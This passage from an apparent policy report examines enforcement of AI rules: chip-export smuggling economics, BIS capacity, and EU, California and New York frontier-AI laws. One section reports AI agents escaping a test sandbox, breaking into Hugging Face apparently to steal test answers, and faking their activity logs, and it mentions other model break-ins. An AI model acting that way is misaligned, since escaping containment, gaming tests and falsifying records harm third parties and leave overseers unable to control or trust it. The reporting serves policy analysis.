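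Epoch AI combines the two methods to estimate a total of 660,000 through 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The 25% detection rate is weakly supported, since Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody appears to have inspected a random sample of exported servers the way Danish officials audited a random sample of taxpayers. Doing so would narrow the range more than another large indictment would.

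### Other estimates

Two earlier estimates used methods like Epoch's. CNAS made one for 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended it to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

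The last two estimates agree fairly well, but this is less reassuring than it would be if all three were independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method, so an error in CNAS's guess about how many chips each seller moves would affect all three.

C4ADS looked only for chips that it could identify in documents. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often as part of larger contracts. The $13.4 million is tiny next to the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. Both counts are minimums, as C4ADS acknowledges, because smugglers who fear being caught are unlikely to name the chips on customs forms.

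Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared what China and Malaysia reported about their trade with each other in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade statistics is what one would expect from smuggling, because a smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to Chinese customs. In October 2026, for example, Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). But national trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port,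 and some of the servers may have held no restricted chips. If the whole gap were smuggled servers at Super Micro's prices, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though many of them could already be counted in the known cases.

### What a smuggler can expect to lose

Suppose a smuggler buys $10 million of servers through a front company and resells them in China for 1.5 times the price, the low end of Epoch AI's markup range. The gain is $5 million before expenses. The maximum civil penalty under the Export Control Reform Act is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, which is $20 million here based on the purchase price. In Becker's model, smuggling is profitable on average if the chance of paying the maximum penalty is below 25%.

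| Chance of paying the maximum | Expected penalty | Average result for the smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | $4 million gain |
| 10% | $2 million | $3 million gain |
| 25% | $5 million | Nothing |
| 80% | $16 million | $11 million loss |

Epoch's preferred detection rate is also 25%, but a detected smuggler may not receive the maximum penalty. If half of detected cases ended in one, the chance would be 12.5% and the smuggler would gain $2.5 million on average. Some chips sell for twice the original price, and at that markup smuggling would be profitable even with a 49% chance of the maximum penalty.

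This calculation treats each shipment separately, so it understates the risk to repeat smugglers. If someone sends ten shipments, each with a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that investigators discover at least one is about 40%. If they then find messages and invoices for the other nine, the maximum penalty rises to $200 million and the expected penalty to about $80 million, well above the total gain of $50 million. A cautious smuggler would therefore use a new front company for each order, but the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent most of their orders through one company.

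The biggest omission is the risk of prison. Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years, and the other two charges against Liaw carry up to five years each. Few people would accept a real risk of such sentences for a share of $5 million. But the threat is much weaker for Shao, who is probably in China, than for Liaw, who lived in California. Fines can also be hard to enforce, because a front company may have no assets left by the time anyone tries to collect.

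Established companies also risk more than a fine. BIS can bar a company from receiving American exports, and a server manufacturer would be unlikely to survive that. This gives such companies good reason not to take part in smuggling knowingly, though they may have less reason to examine a large, profitable order closely.

### What BIS can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finds out what happened to an export mainly by sending someone to check in person. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, it completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, an average of 25 per country. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. The checks cover every kind of controlled export, including aircraft parts and chemicals, so only some concerned AI chips.

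Officers at US embassies and consulates carried out 88% of the checks. According to CNAS, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025, and most known smuggling routes pass through that region. BIS says it is greatly expanding its enforcement staff in 2026. Congress gave the agency about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for 2026, each less than a tenth of what Company-1 spent on servers.

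More visits would help only if officers could tell a working server from a replica. The dummy servers had the right boxes and serial numbers, so counting boxes reveals little about their contents. Turning on a random sample of servers and reading the ID each chip reports would be slower but much harder to fake.

The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed or helped to obtain about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and indictments from its cases rose from 112 to 162. Much of the increase in penalties came from a few large cases. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum in its case.

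Both companies are American, easy to find and able to pay, so BIS could complete every enforcement step once it knew about the violation. Neither case involved smuggled AI chips. The higher penalties are good evidence that BIS is more willing to punish large exporters, but they are little help in judging whether it catches more of the people who repack servers in unmarked boxes.

Licensing also takes staff time. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. That is within the law's 90-day benchmark and about the same as in 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown. The new requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries will add to the workload. If staffing does not grow too, legitimate buyers will wait longer or officials will spend less time on each application.

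Other governments have some of the enforcement capacity that BIS lacks. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, after pressure from Washington, and its customs officers can open containers at the port. But Malaysia also wants data centres that run on American chips, and it has no strong interest of its own in keeping those chips out of China.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

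A chip could also help show where it is. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes to arrive. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within five milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but nothing can make it appear closer. The method gives only a rough distance, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China.

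This method would have hindered the people who used the hair dryer, because a plastic replica with the right sticker cannot sign anything. But someone who extracted the secret key could put it in a device in Malaysia that responded in the chip's place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. BIS would then know only that the chip had stopped responding, and would have to send someone to find out why. Location checks also don't stop Chinese customers from using the chip remotely.

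Nvidia has argued that building tracking or shutdown features into chips would give hackers a way in. It also has a commercial reason to worry, because customers who distrust its chips may buy from the Chinese company Huawei, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The security objection is much stronger against a remote off-switch than against a timed signature, which does not require anyone to read the customer's data or control the chip. It still applies to the signature to some extent, because any added software can contain mistakes. Nvidia has developed optional location software, which suggests that the technical problems are manageable. But optional software is of little use against smugglers, because they are the least likely to turn it on.

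The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for advanced chips and requiring companies to tell BIS when they learn of a diversion. Another bill from that spring, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, proposed paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Such rewards would suit chip smuggling well. The alleged Super Micro scheme needed brokers, warehouse workers, drivers and executives at several companies, and any of them could have told BIS more than a warehouse inspection did.

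### Whether leaky controls still work

Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China make up about a third of the country's computing power and equal what xAI had at the time. Perfect enforcement would have kept those chips out of China, though critics can cite the smuggling as proof that the controls have failed.

But it is only about 3% of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China cannot easily make up the difference at home. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, partly because export controls limit its access to memory and manufacturing equipment.

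Smuggling also makes chips less reliable and more expensive, so Chinese companies get fewer for their money. When the Financial Times reported in 2025 that more than $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China's black market in three months, Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it services only authorized products (Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*). Nvidia had an interest in playing down the problem, and the buyers evidently disagreed about the economics. Still, lack of support is a real disadvantage when thousands of chips have to run together for weeks.

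The controls probably do restrict how much computing power China has, but whether that achieves their purpose is less clear. In December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American ones. Chinese developers may have got there through more efficient methods, by training on the outputs of American models or by using chips they rented abroad, and without the controls the gap might have been smaller or gone. A chip shortage may also limit how many people can use a model more than it limits how good the best model is. The evidence that leaky controls have some effect is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the benefit.

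### When the rules changed

Many of the American chips in China were bought legally. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of these chips at about 220,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 282,000 for all reported smuggling cases. BIS could not have prevented the sales with more inspectors, because Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within BIS's limits.

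The new requirement ended the legal sales and made smuggling more profitable. The $1 billion of black-market sales that the Financial Times reported came in the following three months. In July the US government reversed its decision, but China then restricted imports of the H20, so legal sales did not simply resume.

The H200 shows even more clearly how changing the legal text changes what counts as a violation. It was one of the chips in the Super Micro indictment, and selling it to China without a licence remains illegal. But in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its licensing policy the next month. Prosecutors charged Liaw in March 2026. By that month Nvidia was restarting production of the H200 for China, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. Every licence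 BIS grants for the H200 removes a reason to smuggle it, but also gives China computing power that the original rule was meant to deny.

Political will also affected enforcement. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chips in most of the world, including Malaysia and Singapore. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in its annual report it called the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have alienated allies. It formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026, in the same document that introduced licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because of diversion. In the intervening 18 months, American companies could generally ship advanced chips to those countries without a licence, and BIS had to find out afterwards whether the chips had stayed there.

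## Laws for frontier developers in the EU, California and New York

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their regulators already know who they are and where to find them, unlike BIS, which has to look for smugglers who hide behind front companies. Regulators have much more trouble seeing what happens inside the developers, and the EU, California and New York have all passed laws that rely mainly on the developers to report it.

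### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

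| Duty | EU | California | New York | What a regulator can see unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Code signatories send one to the AI Office | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | The text, but not whether staff follow it |
| Risk assessment | Code signatories report to the AI Office before release | Publish a summary at release; report on internal use every three months | Publish a summary at release | How a released model behaves, but little about unreleased ones |
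| Incident report | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Incidents that an outside victim notices |
| Whistleblower protection | EU-wide protection and a reporting tool | Protection for staff who work on safety risks | No section of its own | Nothing, unless someone comes forward |

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A voluntary code of practice supplies the details, and signatories can use it to show compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign and must show compliance another way.

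SB 53 leaves even more to the companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. They must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to make years of voluntary promises enforceable by the state.

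SB 53 introduced a requirement that developers send California summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, though the public does not see them. In July 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no major developer published such assessments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), finds little guidance on what these reports should contain, and proposes that they cover a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and who oversees it.

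### Safety promises that companies write themselves

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

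OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

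The Midas Project found the alleged violation by comparing two public documents, so detecting it required few resources. Proving it would be harder, even for a prosecutor with a large budget, who would have to argue about what OpenAI meant by a rule it wrote itself. OpenAI also designed the tests that decide whether the rule applies, and it can reword the rule before the next release.

Developers often reword their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and checked whether the company's own account of each revision mentioned the material changes. The accounts failed to identify 64% of these changes on a strict standard, or 30% if a vague mention of the type of commitment counts. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%)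 than a strengthening (52%).

An AI model did the first round of coding, and no human checked it independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An unmentioned change may also be legal. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification, but the justification can be general and need not list the promises the company dropped. Zhu proposes requiring a list of dropped promises. The list would make violations easier to detect at almost no cost to the state, much as Danish employers' wage reports do for the tax office.

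Even now, an outsider can usually compare the old and new texts. But in nine cases, developers replaced a file without giving it a new version label, so anyone who had not kept the earlier copy would have had to find it in an archive.

It is much harder to check whether companies do what their frameworks say. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about half the available points, and most companies got nothing for securing their model weights. The scores were based on what companies had disclosed, so a zero could mean poor security or good security that the company hadn't described publicly.

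### The hack that California did not need to hear about

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the internet and used it to escape. They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack.

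Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. It did so before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California's regulators learned of one of the most serious AI safety failures so far because Hugging Face had good security staff.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, according to the state. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports, said that it "did not meet the threshold". Developers must report loss of control over a model only if someone is injured or killed, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an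 evaluation designed to provoke it.

The deception clause might have applied, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and OpenAI was testing their hacking, not their honesty. But the state would also have had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. More inspectors at the Office of Emergency Services would not have changed the result, because officials knew about the hack and concluded that the text did not cover it. The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so a similar incident would be more likely to require a report there.

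Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill also required annual outside audits, which could have revealed problems that never harmed anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

Without audits, employees are the most likely source of information about a hidden incident. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law or "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk (California Legislature), but only if their job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed this protection, and contractors lost it, according to the Assembly's analysis. An engineer on another team who found suspicious logs might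 have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and would be a weak basis for reporting a hack that the state considers outside SB 53.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

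These powers matter most when a company is reluctant to cooperate. The EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before getting it in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Since August, the EU has been able to punish a company that refuses an information request for that alone.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

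The Office has also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that broke into three outside organizations. The Office found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. No fine or formal order against any developer has been made public so far, but four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind.

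*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these hacks. The Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and at least one of OpenAI's models was unreleased. The Commission can reply that developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. If a court rejects that argument, the EU, like California, will have a known incident that its law does not cover.

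The Office's staff is small for its task. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the total at more than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two units that handle compliance and the most advanced models employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027. Those 71 people amount to roughly two for each company that received a request in August, and some of them have other duties. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes the Office's difficulty recruiting.

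The Office seems to prefer persuasion to penalties. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when these dialogues are not enough. That could reflect a shortage of staff or will, or a sensible view that developers will share more with a regulator that does not start with a fine. Pressure from the US government may also be a factor. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, notes that President Trump has objected to the EU's large antitrust fines on American technology companies.

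If the Office fines a developer, it should be able to collect, because OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Clearview, sell to millions of Europeans. In September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models and said of the Act, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Other parts of the Act are less advanced. National authorities police most AI systems that companies build on top of models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that they can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, but many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, largely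 because the technical standards were not ready. The lack of capacity changed the law itself, because legislators delayed the rules rather than let them apply with few people able to enforce them.

### Small fines in California and New York

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Requests to more than 30 companies |
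| SB 53 | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | An investigation of the OpenAI hack |
| RAISE Act | New York attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None; not yet in force |

An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $30 million by releasing a model before finishing its promised tests. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so a 5% chance of paying it would cancel the gain. In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation, so a developer certain to be fined for one violation would still be $29 million ahead, and the attorney general would have to prove 30 violations to remove the profit.

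In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office was creating an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He has since announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack, though it is unclear whether he is relying on SB 53. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

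Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can't check most of this compliance because incident reports and risk summaries are confidential and, according to CalMatters (2025), exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without company names, which should at least show how many incidents developers have reported.

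### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could make state enforcement irrelevant by overriding the California and New York laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), 36 state attorneys general opposed the measure, and Congress left it out.

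In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. That is difficult while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. No court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

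States have meanwhile kept legislating. Illinois has passed a similar law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks despite federal opposition. States may still hesitate to hire specialists for a law that could soon be overridden, though there is no direct evidence that any have.

### What happened with New York City's hiring law

SB 53 is too new for anyone to have measured compliance properly. The best-studied precedent is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it each year for racial and gender bias. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, and each day can count as a separate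 violation.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, so those figures do not prove mass disobedience. Some employers probably used no automated tool. Others may have used one lawfully without an audit, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the software's score less weight than that, and it does not have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

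Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, and lawyers often treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had an incentive to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law on automated hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% did not reach the right place.

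The comparison is unusually good evidence that enforcement capacity limits AI rules. A more thorough search of the same companies, under the same legal text, found many more possible violations. But the auditors could call them only "potential" because they too lacked proof that each tool fell under the law. Better staff could have found more cases to investigate, while a duty to declare every hiring tool, including exempt ones, would have made it possible to tell which employers were breaking the law.

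SB 53 avoids part of this problem. Its thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, so if a company as large as OpenAI published no safety framework, the violation would be obvious. The incident reports it requires have the same weakness as the hiring audits. If a developer sends California no reports, it may have had no serious incidents, judged its incidents too minor to report, or hidden them.

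### The case for light enforcement

SB 53 covers a handful of well-known companies whose releases are closely followed by journalists, researchers and rivals, while New York City's hiring law covers thousands of employers, most of which nobody watches. SB 53's supporters can argue that a small office is enough to watch so few companies, and that a developer selling to banks and governments loses more from a reputation for breaking safety promises than from a $1 million fine. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that lies about its tests commits a second violation.

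Two think tanks argue for keeping the law narrow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the approach, but warns that quarterly summaries could become a formality if nobody at the Office of Emergency Services analyses them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) treats the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, while developers choose their own methods and the government checks their claims. On that view, the state's ability to check those claims matters more than the low fines.

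The robots.txt experiments give this defence some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept public promises that any website owner could check. The defence is weaker for promises about what happens inside a company. Developers can also avoid accusations of lying by promising less. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels.

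Companies sometimes disclose failures that no law requires them to report. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face attack and let outside researchers investigate part of it, and Anthropic and Meta later described incidents of their own. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI came forward. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it months later from Reuters.

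## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Enforcement fails at different points between violation and penalty across the eight cases. The table compares the cases and shows the weakest step in each.

| Case | Binding and clear? | Can outsiders see a violation? | Can anyone identify and reach the violator? | Sanction so far | Observed compliance | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
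| Robots.txt | Clear but not binding | Yes, in server logs | Only if the crawler gives its real name | Network blocking | High for some named bots, near zero for headless browsers | Identifying anonymous crawlers |
| Books and images in training data | Binding, but courts disagree on fair use | Rarely | Usually, unless training took place abroad | $1.5 billion settlement | Unknown | Noticing the copying |
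| Clearview | Binding, with its scope disputed in the UK | Yes | Identified, but out of Europe's reach | About €100 million in fines, apparently unpaid | Scraping continues | Collecting the fines |
| Sexual deepfakes | Binding and fairly clear for explicit images | In public posts, not private groups | Large platforms yes, small sites often not | A few prosecutions, no known platform fine | Most platforms checked have a reporting form; removal rates unknown | Noticing copies |
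| Likenesses and labels | Varies by place; many duties are new | Mostly when the person is famous | Usually the platform | Lawsuits, no known labelling fine | Platforms labelled about 30% of test posts in 2025 | Noticing copies of ordinary people |
| Open-weight licences | Clear in parts, possibly unenforceable | Rarely | Often not | Bans by hosting sites, no known licence suit | Unknown | Noticing misuse |
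| Chip exports | Binding, but often changed | Rarely | Sellers often, buyers in China no | Prosecutions | Perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 | Noticing diversion |
| Frontier-developer laws | Binding, but companies write much of the detail | In published documents, not inside the company | Yes | No known fine | Mostly unknown | Noticing internal conduct |

Noticing violations is the weakest step in six of the eight cases, as the enforcement hypothesis predicts. But a violation can also be hard to notice because no law requires anyone to keep a record of it. Visibility alone is not enough for enforcement, since Clearview's practices are well known and anyone can check whether a platform labels an AI-made video.

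### Comparisons under a single rule

Every crawler in the Duke experiment was given the same robots.txt file on the same site. Kim and colleagues published scores for 28 bots, along with whether each operator had promised to obey such files. Sorting the bots by that promise separates having a known operator from having made a public commitment, which usually go together.

| Type of bot | Number | Scored above 0.9 under the full ban | Best score |
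|---|---|---|---|
| Operator had promised to comply | 18 | 11 | 1.000 |
| Known operator, no known promise | 5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| General-purpose tool that anyone can run | 5 | 0 | 0.012 |

Having a known operator made little difference unless that operator had promised to comply. Site owners could recognize ByteDance's crawler as easily as OpenAI's, so reputation explains this pattern better than detectability alone. But operators that already intend to comply are the most likely to promise it, so the promise may be more a sign of good conduct than a cause of it.

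AI assistants' page fetchers are a closer match because they all do the same job. Liu and colleagues asked assistants to open pages that robots.txt disallowed. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed. Other companies ran 23 fetchers for apps in ChatGPT's store. One of these fetched robots.txt and respected it, while 20 never requested it. Small operators have little reputation to lose, and few people watch them. Some may never have heard of robots.txt, like most of the artists in the same study.

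Li and colleagues reported the same kind of violation to X under two different rules. X removed every nude image reported as copyright infringement and none reported under its own nudity policy. The images were equally easy to find, because the researchers told X exactly where each one was. The reports also differed in that the copyright ones went in about a week later and the nudity form asked for an official ID, which might have caused problems because the women pictured were not real. But X never answered the nudity reports, even to ask for more details. The threat of damages under copyright law is still the most likely explanation, which supports both Becker's view that penalties matter and the view that legal text matters, because the text created the penalty.

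New York City's hiring law is the closest of these cases to a test of enforcement effort. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations where city officials had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department had a formal enforcement workbook but did not use it. The department also did not consult the city's technology office. It therefore already had some of the capacity it needed, and poor management or a lack of interest may have kept officials from using it. The legal text also limited enforcement. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively and job seekers no right to sue.

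### When the text changed and the enforcers did not

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to a company statement on the financial site TipRanks. The company recorded no H20 sales to China in the following quarter (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) achieved this without inspecting any warehouses.

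Falling demand is a possible but unlikely explanation for the drop. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use, and it would not have built up so much if it had expected its customers to leave. The ban is a weaker explanation for what happened later, because China's own restrictions had become an obstacle by late August. Asianet Newsable reports that sales had still not resumed by then, even though some Chinese customers had licences.

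The effect of the legal text depended heavily on whom it addressed. A new clause stopped Nvidia, a public company with audited accounts, within days, but an older clause in the same body of law had not stopped black-market sellers of the B200. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on that market, even though exporting it to China without a licence was already illegal.

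The Anthropic settlement allows a comparison between books for which the defendant, the lawyers and the evidence of downloading were the same. A pirated book with a timely US copyright registration brought its owners about $3,100 before costs, while an unregistered book from the same pirate library brought nothing. Registered books may have been more valuable on average, but the settlement set one price per work, so differences in value cannot explain the difference in payment. The legal text, by requiring registration, excluded the unregistered books, whereas poor records excluded those in Books3.

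Statutory damages also made the lawsuit worth bringing. If damages had been limited to one lost $20 sale for each of the 482,460 works, the claim would have totaled less than $10 million, about a tenth of what the judge awarded the authors' lawyers in fees. No firm would have worked 22,500 hours for a share of that. Class-action rules also helped make the lawsuit worthwhile.

### Reputation, political will and the text

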